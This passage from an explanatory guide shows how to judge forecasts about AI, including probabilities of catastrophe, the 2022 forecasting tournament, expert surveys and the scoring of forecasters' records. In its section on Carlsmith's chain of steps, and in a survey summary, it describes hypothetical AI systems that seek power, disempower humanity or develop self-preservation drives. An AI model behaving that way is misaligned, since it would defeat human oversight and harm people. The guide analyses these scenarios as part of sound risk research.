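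With that change, the method suits questions about how people will behave. To forecast whether rival AI companies would keep an agreement to limit the size of their training runs, experts could list arms treaties, fishing quotas and the pause in genetic engineering that biologists agreed to in 1974, and record whether the parties kept, broke or renegotiated each one. The method is much less useful for forecasting when AGI will arrive. The atomic bomb arrived less than seven years after the discovery of fission, while more than seventy years of work on controlled fusion hasn't yet produced commercial power. An expert who rates one of these as more similar to AGI must still explain why AI research would go the same way.

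## Judging probabilities of catastrophe

Probabilities of human extinction, such as Hubinger's 10%, are harder to screen than dates or capabilities, because the event has no precedent and nobody would be left to score the forecast. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor, who also drew the comparison with factory electrification, argue that governments should not act on these numbers. Their argument has five premises:

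1. A government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them reasons that a sceptic could accept. If it relies on a probability, someone has to justify the probability.
2. A forecaster can do this in only three ways: by counting similar past cases, by calculating from a theory that fits the world, or by pointing to a record of accurate forecasts.
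3. No past cases resemble extinction by AI closely enough to count.
4. No theory is good enough to calculate it from.
5. No record can show that a forecaster is skilled at predicting it.

Without any of the three, they conclude, the forecaster is guessing, and the number only makes the guess look like a measurement.

Both premises hold up well, though the one about past cases is a matter of degree, as they admit. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts, while Freitas-Groff's estimates for AI ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. They support the premise about theory by comparing AI with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones occur, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI forecasters have no comparable physics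 for technological progress or government policy.

### Measuring skill at rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor support the last premise by imagining two forecasters. F knows and reports the true probability of every event. G does the same but never reports less than 1%, so she gives 1% to an event whose real chance is one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The question is how many forecasts it would take before F had a 95% chance of a better score than G.

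Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, they estimate that it takes around a hundred million forecasts to tell F from G. Under the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), it takes around a trillion. If G's floor is ε, her probabilities are off for only a fraction ε of events, and only slightly. F's average advantage is then roughly ε² under the first rule and ε³ under the second. An advantage that small can't be distinguished from luck until the number of forecasts reaches about 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶, which for ε = 0.01 are 10⁸ and 10¹².

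These numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, they would agree on 99% of them, and chance would affect both their scores equally on those. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule, and only the thousand or so with a true probability below 1% would distinguish F from G. G's forecasts imply that ten of those thousand events will happen, and F's imply five. That difference is hard to detect but not impossible, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call the overestimation of rare events undetectable.

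The test still wouldn't reveal much about extinction, because the thousand questions would have to concern things like coups and earthquakes, and skill at forecasting those may not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point with the example of a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections and then claims, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Testing smaller probabilities also takes far more questions. If a forecaster gives a probability of 1 in 100,000 to events that are much rarer, about 300,000 of them must fail to happen before her record is strong evidence that her estimates are too high.

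### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, but in words that readers interpret differently. She imagines a sceptic who puts extinction by AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. A more worried person puts extinction at 10% but already gives the attack an 80% chance, so it would raise that person's estimate only to 10.2%. The numbers show where the two disagree and what would change their minds.

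The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack times one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is already ten times the sceptic's total. This helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have found the inconsistency if the sceptic had only said "negligible" and "more worrying".

Hickman also argues that changes in a forecast are informative. Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers disagreed about whether it would happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. However, that question was settled within three months, and there have been many invasions in the past. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such forecasts and would like more of them about AI's measurable effects. The example is a good reason to publish and update probabilities, but it doesn't support any particular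 probability of extinction.

A reader of the essay raised the stronger objection that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. That is itself a forecast, and it has no past cases, theory or track record to support it. They also say that Lina Khan's estimate of 15%, given when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, is about a thousand times too high to count as optimistic. That implies an optimistic estimate of around 0.015%, which they don't explain.

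They answer that the burden of proof is unequal, because the people who cite high probabilities want to restrict others' freedom. This is a reasonable rule about when to coerce people, but it doesn't make the risk small. Governments also have to decide what to do in the meantime. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares governments' position with NASA's before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to cite, but NASA still had to choose whether to launch. A screener can accept that a number alone shouldn't decide a burdensome policy and still not treat that number as zero.

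Another reader noticed that a single probability of doom doesn't show how much a policy would change it, which is what a policymaker most needs to know. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids assuming nobody does anything about them. AI has no such baseline, because people create the risk, and companies work on making AI controllable partly because customers want products that follow instructions. A forecast of 10% therefore combines a judgment about the danger with a guess about how well people will respond. The screener should ask for two probabilities, one with the policy and one without.

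### The 2022 tournament

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the best exercise of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate or biology. *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers hoped the two groups would reach a common estimate by arguing in teams for prize money, drawing on the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill. Because the prizes could not wait until 2100, the organisers rewarded participants on the long-term questions for predicting each other's forecasts.

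| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight. They cover AI only and are separate from the tournament's figures for extinction from any cause, which *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives as 6% for the median specialist and 1% for the median superforecaster.

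*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither side had materially changed the other's views. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is because the participants had so little evidence to offer. In the participants' written reasons, some speculated that AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster, and others that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI. The participants' records can't settle the dispute either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the groups were about equally accurate on the short-term questions.

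A repeat would be hard to interpret because participants are paid for predicting each other's answers. This works only if looking for the truth is the easiest way to predict them. Now that the medians are public, participants could start from 3% and 0.38% and adjust slightly, which would bring their answers closer together without making them any better supported.

### Surveys and panels of 2025 and 2026

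More recent exercises have involved more people but haven't solved the problem. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the average Metaculus forecast for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with about three percentage points of that from AI. The AI portion matches the AI experts' median in the tournament, but this is weak confirmation because the Metaculus question includes near-extinction and Metaculus users could have read the tournament's results.

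Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers about the reasons for their views on existential risk. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its users can switch off, and the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. A newspaper could therefore use the survey to report either that experts are worried or that they think the worry is exaggerated, but neither statement implies a probability of catastrophe.

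Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety research, and suggested that explaining its concepts better would help. That may be right, but people who find a danger implausible also have less reason to read about it. Only a tenth of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports probabilities from the largest recent panel, 272 experts questioned in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. They gave the highest probability, 21.5%, to AI with dangerous capabilities,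 such as designing weapons or deceiving people.

A catastrophe here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion in 2021 dollars, so an event far short of extinction would count. The experts could also choose among very different kinds of harm, including damage to democracy, so two people who both answered 10% may have had different disasters in mind. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

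Their panel did forecast the effect of a policy. Even with practical safety measures in place, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe. The risks overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong to several categories. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be over 70%. A screener who sees only the separate figures should still ask whether the experts would accept a total near that. She should also check how such reports cite earlier work. Saeri and colleagues give the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI as roughly 3%, which leaves out the superforecasters.

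### Checking a chain of steps

Some forecasters break a catastrophe down into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the probabilities. The best-known example is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written when he worked at Open Philanthropy. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that make plans and understand how power would help them. He then estimated the chance of each step below by 2070, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

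| Step | Probability | Why it might fail, or how he chose the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | His own forecast, informed by Open Philanthropy's research |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Collections of narrower systems may do the work as well |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | Training may remove the tendency, and testing may expose it |
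| Some seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller accidents may prompt people to fix the problem first |
| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | People may contain the systems after the first great damage |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | He had not thought about this step very much |

The product is about a 5% chance that humanity permanently loses control of its future, which need not involve extinction. In the terms used to trace the *AI 2027* model, the total is derived from steps that are all judged, so the multiplication adds no evidence. Separating the steps is still useful because a critic can dispute them one at a time.

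The screener first changes the inputs to see how much the total depends on them.

| Change to Carlsmith's figures | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Every step ten points higher, with the last capped at 99% | 12.5% |
| Every step ten points lower | 1.6% |
| Only one of the 40% steps raised to 50% | 6.4% |
| Only the last step raised to 99% | 5.4% |
| The first two steps treated as certain | 9.9% |

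Ten points is a small error for a judgment about 2070, but shifting all six figures by that much in the same direction raises the overall probability to about two and a half times its original value or cuts it to about a third. The errors could easily all go the same way, because one person with one general outlook chose all six figures. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about. A screener should treat the 5% as the middle of a very wide range and spend her time on the two steps at 40%, where an error of a given size matters most.

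Next, the reviewer checks that each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. Suppose that two steps each have a 50% chance and that both are much likelier if governments are careless. If the first step has happened, governments have probably been careless, so the chance of the second might now be 90%. The chance of both is then 45%, not the 25% found by multiplying the two original figures. Carlsmith concedes that it's hard to imagine fully that the earlier steps have happened, and that people may treat the steps as less connected than they are.

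Then she looks for ways the same outcome could happen without one of the steps. A laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. Carlsmith therefore calls his total a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power for themselves, so his 5% doesn't cover all the danger from AI.

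In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note gives no new figures for the steps, so readers can't tell which judgment changed. The estimate could rise almost as much without any more pessimism about safety. Someone who thinks AI progress since 2021 has made the first two steps almost certain, but keeps his other four figures, gets 9.9% (last row of the table).

### Whether long chains bias the answer

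Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was far too low and blamed the method of multiplying the probabilities of several steps. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that people try to look reasonably uncertain about each step and so choose figures not far from 50%. Multiplying n such figures gives about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the 1.6% that six steps would give and the 12.5% that three would give. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

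Carlsmith had anticipated this criticism and rewritten his argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%. Multiplied together, they give 4.6%, almost the same as his six-step version. But he had adjusted his figures to be consistent, and he admitted that he was by then used to thinking in six steps, so the agreement doesn't rule out that the number of steps influenced his estimates.

Soares also objected that Carlsmith's argument requires several conditions to all be met for catastrophe, rather than for survival. Carlsmith had reworded it as a forecast that things will go well, but that version still treats any one of several favourable events as enough for survival. Soares suggests listing what survival requires, such as at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research community. Someone who gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gets a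 22.5% chance of survival by multiplying them.

Carlsmith replied that some forecasts do require many things to happen. The chance that a lottery winner is struck by lightning while a shark eats him is tiny, and it would be wrong to raise the estimate just because the chain of events is long. He also doubted that survival requires all three of Soares's conditions, since people might, for instance, solve an easy problem in less than 20 years. He is right about this, and the objection applies less to his own chain, because almost any story of AI taking over includes powerful systems, a failure to make them safe and a failure to stop them. He accepted one correction and said he was considering a higher figure for the fifth step, because a world that has already suffered a trillion dollars of damage from AI is more likely to lose control entirely.

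Other people's figures for the same chain also suggest that its length doesn't determine the answer. Soares got 69% with six steps and 77% with three. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, chose his figures before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%. Soares's two answers differ by eight points, but his six-step answer is more than sixty points above Shah's. A screener should therefore ask for a version with fewer steps and a list of conditions for the opposite outcome, but she shouldn't dismiss an estimate just because it has six steps.

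She should also ask whether the forecaster estimated the steps before the total. As illustrations, *The Economics of p(doom)* breaks well-known people's estimates into steps. It divides the estimate of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who puts the risk below 0.01%, into four steps and sets three of them at 1%. Anyone can work backwards like this from any total, but steps chosen that way don't support it.

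### Allowing for a flawed argument

Even a careful calculation may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's figure is really the probability of the event if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

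They give the example of a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The second half of the formula is the product of these two chances, or one in a million. The true risk is therefore about a thousand times the reported one, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

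A probability estimate can be wrong because of a flaw in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the arithmetic. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield four to eight megatons, but it yielded fifteen. They understood the physics but had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. Another physicist gave a probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at CERN's larger collider (*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, 2017), but no human argument is reliable enough to support a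 number that small.

Arguments about AI are much less secure than those in particle physics, so suppose there is a 20% chance that the reasoning behind an estimate is badly wrong.

| Stated probability of catastrophe | Result if the risk is 1% when the reasoning is wrong | Result if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.2% | 2% |
| 5% | 4.2% | 6% |
| 99% | 79% | 81% |

The allowance raises the tiny estimate by a factor of at least 2,000, hardly changes the moderate one and lowers the near-certain one by about twenty percentage points. These changes quantify the objection that uncertainty weakens very low estimates as well as very high ones. A sceptic who says one in a million and a pessimist who says 99% both claim that their reasoning is almost certainly right, and a screener should discount either figure unless the forecaster can defend that claim.

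The 20%, the 1% and the 10% are judgments too. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point when they write that a model can't be used to estimate its own chance of being wrong. Ord and colleagues agree that accurate values can't be obtained, but the table shows that rough ones are enough to rule out extreme confidence. The formula also doesn't make every activity look dangerous. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and with no mechanism for either, the two possibilities cancel out.

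The allowance for error can be smaller when a conclusion is supported by independent arguments. The safety case for CERN's collider held first that any tiny black holes would evaporate. Second, any that didn't evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, and the harmlessness of black holes made naturally by cosmic rays implies that charged ones from the collider would be harmless too. Third, even stable, neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or, when made by cosmic rays, already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The Earth would be in danger only if all three arguments failed. Someone who offers several reasons why AI is safe should likewise show that they don't all depend on one assumption, such as that people will always be able to switch it off.

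### Risk models for cyber and biological harm

Researchers have applied the step-by-step approach to narrower dangers, where records exist for some of the steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the risk from each kind of attack into the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely an attack is to succeed and how much harm a successful attack does. The researchers first used intelligence on cyber threats and past cases to estimate these four quantities for a world with little or no AI. They then chose measures of AI ability and estimated how each level of ability would change the quantities. For one scenario they ran a Delphi study with security experts, and they also experimented with language models as estimators. Finally, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from its range and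 combines the values to produce a spread of possible losses.

An example with invented numbers shows why the separate steps matter. If 50 groups each attack four times a year, 10% of attacks succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected annual loss is $20 million. If AI lets each group attack six times a year and raises the success rate to 15%, the expected loss rises to $45 million. Together, the two 50% increases more than double the loss, and an analyst can check each claim separately.

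The biological version has to rely much more on judgment. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity experts can consult decades of breach reports and databases of software flaws, while experts on biological attacks have to reason about events that have never happened. The paper therefore recommends that panels include people who know biological weapons and defences and people who can interpret AI test scores. It also recommends training panel members in calibration and carefully recording where they disagree.

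| Step | Cyberattacks | Biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers and attempts | Partly checkable against threat intelligence, though many attacks go unreported | Very few known cases, so mostly judged |
| Chance of success without AI | Partly checkable against breach reports | Judged, apart from separate laboratory tasks |
| Harm from a success | Checkable for ordinary attacks, but not for unprecedented ones | Natural outbreaks give a rough guide |
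| How much AI changes each step | Testable in exercises and later against new incidents | Testable for separate tasks, but judged for a whole attack |

Even the cyber models have weaknesses. Only one expert reviewed each baseline, and a language model used as an estimator may be repeating opinions from its training data, as language models asked about extinction seem to do. A simulation also understates the range of outcomes if it draws each quantity independently when the quantities actually rise together. For example, a better AI may attract more attackers and also help each of them succeed.

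Ord and colleagues suggest testing a model of rare disasters by checking whether it also predicts smaller, more common ones correctly. If a cyber model forecasts 300 successful attacks of a certain kind next year and investigators find 30, the screener should also discount its estimate of a national blackout. If they find about 300, she can trust its figures for ordinary attacks, but its blackout estimate still depends on its assumptions about defences that nobody has yet breached. Screeners can seldom make even this comparison for biological models. If researchers showed that beginners complete a laboratory task twice as often with an AI's help, a screener could accept that result, but it would not follow that AI doubles the risk of a pandemic. Attackers would also have to want one, obtain the materials and complete every other step without being caught.

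## Checking the forecaster's record, expertise and interests

When a forecast rests on judgment, as most probabilities of catastrophe do, a screener often can't retrace how the expert reached it. But she can still score the expert's earlier forecasts, check whether they ever had a chance to learn from their mistakes, and find out what they gain from being believed.

### Scoring a record

The usual measure is the average Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table scores two invented forecasters on five real questions about the end of 2025. The first concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the outcomes of the other four.

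| By the end of 2025 | Outcome | Ana's forecast | Ben's forecast | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the olympiad | Yes | 80% | 40% | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| AI solves 40% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Yes | 70% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together earn $20 billion a year | Yes | 70% | 40% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
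| AI solves 85% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | No | 60% | 30% | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 2% of Americans call technology the country's biggest problem | No | 20% | 30% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Average | | | | 0.124 | 0.230 |

Ana's record looks much better than Ben's only because of one question. The best AI systems at the 2025 olympiad scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the minimum for gold. If they had scored one point less, Ana's average would have been 0.244 and Ben's 0.190.

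Five questions also say almost nothing about calibration. To measure it, a screener groups a person's forecasts by stated probability and counts how many in each group came true. If the person is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the events given 70% will have happened. But calibration alone isn't enough, as a standard formula shows. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, use it to score AI forecasters:

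Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on the questions and equals 0.25 when half the events happen. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones.

Suppose that half of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25, but the forecasts don't show which events are more likely. A second forecaster says 80% for 50 of the events, of which 40 happen, and 20% for the rest, of which 10 happen. She is equally well calibrated, and her resolution of 0.09 improves her score to 0.16. If she had said 95% and 5% instead, her overconfidence would have worsened it to about 0.18.

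### How many questions it takes

*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives a way to check whether a gap between two people's scores could be luck. If their forecasts typically differ by δ, then over N questions chance alone gives the gap between their average scores a standard deviation of up to δ/√N. Ana's and Ben's forecasts differ by about 0.28, so over five questions the standard deviation could be as high as 0.125, which is more than the actual gap of 0.106. They would need about 28 questions before a gap that size exceeded two standard deviations.

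Real forecasters are usually closer together. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculated how many questions someone must answer to have an 80% chance of showing a real advantage over the price on a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. They assumed the person typically disagrees with the market by 15 percentage points.

| True advantage in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 14 |
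| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |

These figures also assume that outcomes are independent, but AI outcomes are correlated, since one year of fast progress settles dozens of questions in the optimists' favour. If each of n outcomes has correlation ρ with every other, and one forecaster is always more optimistic than the other, the questions carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, fifty questions carry less information than five independent ones.

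For the same reason, a tournament victory is weak evidence of skill. *Who has the best probabilities?* reports that its author won a contest on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002, and attributes the win to luck. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) simulated a ten-question tournament 10,000 times. Skilled forecasters who reported their honest probabilities did worse than lucky unskilled ones, and skilled forecasters who deliberately exaggerated did best. In the simulations in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), even 100 questions were too few to identify the most accurate contestants.

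A forecaster's record can also look good because the questions were easy. Anyone who forecasts every month that AGI won't arrive that month will have a nearly perfect score so far. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) corrects for this by comparing each score with other people's scores on the same question. The screener should also compare the record with a rule that needs no expertise, such as assuming the present trend will continue.

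### What the records show

The best-known study of AI predictions is less useful than its reputation suggests. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala went through a collection of 257 statements about the future of AI, found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, and reduced each to a single year. They reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts', and that both resembled predictions that had already failed. More than a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away.

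The 95 predictions came from people who had chosen to publish a date, so they were not a random sample. Those people also meant different things by human-level AI. Most of the dates were still in the future, so the study could compare the predictions with one another but could check few of them against what happened. The most serious problem is that the comparison of experts and non-experts was a mistake. Katja Grace reported in 2016 that the data had no column for expertise, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread a column recording how each person had arrived at the prediction. A screener should therefore give that comparison no weight, although the clustering at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on it.

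Resolved questions are better evidence. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved, including four about AI's scores on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
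| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same rapid progress in language models produced all four outcomes, so underestimating them was closer to one large error than to four. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' numbers and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. The participants also expected much more carbon capture and much cheaper green hydrogen than the world had by 2024, so they didn't underestimate technological progress in general.

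Across all 38 questions, neither group beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about existential risk. So a participant's success on these questions is no reason to prefer their estimate of the probability of extinction, which nobody can score directly.

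Surveys of researchers have a mixed record. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the 32 milestones in the 2016 AI Impacts survey, such as writing a school essay. By 2023, six had come sooner than the median forecast and six later. The 2022 survey repeated the questions, and nine milestones soon arrived earlier than forecast and none later. None of the forecast dates had yet passed, so that count could include forecasts that were too late but not ones that were too early. The stronger evidence against the forecasts is that eight of the nine milestones fell outside the researchers' 90% ranges. ChatGPT reached five milestones about three months after the survey, although the median forecasts for them ranged from four to ten years.

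The same caution applies to the newest results from the LEAP panel, because questions that settled early did so because progress was fast, and slower ones may still be open. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares panel forecasts with events up to October 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, himself a panelist, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel did, and it had reached 94% by September. The panel underestimated progress by less where the forecast date has passed. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

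The panel has since shifted its views in the direction that would correct its earlier errors. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute again asked it to rate, on a ten-point scale, how much AI will affect society by 2040. The superforecasters' average had risen from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. But the median expert still didn't expect AI to do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success until 2030, and the median superforecaster didn't expect it until 2028. The best system had already reached three hours, so eight hours was less than one and a half doublings away, which would take about five months at METR's latest rate. The panel's next round, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy, and those forecasts will take longer to score.

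People who expected rapid progress have made errors in both directions. Epoch AI reports on 421 people who forecast 2025. Most were early in their careers, half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad result. Across five tests, their median forecasts were almost exact on two, too low by 13 and 20 percentage points on two others, and too high by 7 points on the last. They expected three AI companies to earn $16 billion a year by December, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to call technology the country's biggest problem, but only 0.6% did. Those who expected human-level machines soon scored about as well as those who expected them later.

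Some forecasts were clearly too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later revised that estimate to about 75%. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) finds that only one of five settled public predictions came true. The failures include Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code in 2025.

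Todd judges the company leaders much less harshly. He thinks a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well. The two verdicts are compatible, because the ledger counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a failure and Todd counts it as a near miss. The ledger is also meant to grade the loudest predictions, which are probably bolder than average.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI test scores, mathematical ability and revenue would rise. The clearest case is the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, in which the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026. Forecasters have more often overestimated how quickly jobs and public opinion would change. A screener can ask whether similar forecasts have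 tended to err in one direction, but shouldn't assume that the error will continue, since forecasters have begun to correct for it.

### When experts should be good at forecasting

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about expert intuition. Klein studied firefighters and nurses who made good decisions in seconds, while Kahneman studied professionals whose confident predictions were little better than chance. In a joint 2009 paper, they agreed that intuition becomes reliable only when the environment contains regular patterns and the expert has practised for a long time with prompt feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence does not show whether those conditions were met.

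Forecasts of next year's test scores come fairly close to meeting both conditions, because the scores follow trends and forecasters learn within months how accurate they were. Todd says that in early 2025 he set his forecasts halfway between an old, slow trend and a new, fast one, and that they improved after he saw the results and corrected this. Forecasts of AGI meet neither condition, because AGI has never arrived and no forecaster has been able to compare a predicted date with the actual one.

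People without feedback may fall back on a number that sounds reasonable. Alexander noticed that the survey's expected milestone dates moved later by a median of three years between 2016 and 2022. Researchers with a settled view of the dates would not have moved them without new evidence, while researchers who always said "about six years from now" would have moved them by six years. The actual shift was halfway between. The researchers also gave 2027 as the date when AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, but Alexander's judges ruled that it had reached that level in 2019.

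Such mistakes are less surprising if doing AI research and forecasting AI are different skills. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that a specialist in one kind of algorithm can publish papers without being good at judging trends across the field. Many AI forecasts also require knowledge of the work that AI will affect. Hinton understood neural networks better than almost anyone, but his forecast about radiologists also depended on what radiologists do, and reading scans is only part of their job.

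Knowing the affected field isn't enough either. Epoch AI mentions a study in which biologists and superforecasters both greatly underestimated how much language models would help people with biological work. Neither group had followed the models closely enough. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, warns that there is little evidence that superforecasters' skill extends to technical subjects or distant dates. The evidence of their skill comes mainly from short-term questions about politics and economics.

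The screener can identify the expertise that each step of a forecast requires. If a computer scientist predicts that AI will cause a pandemic by 2032, she has the expertise to predict what the models will be able to do. She is not an expert on how hard it is to grow and spread a virus, so the screener should look for a virologist who supports that step. Neither of them is necessarily good at estimating a probability from the steps.

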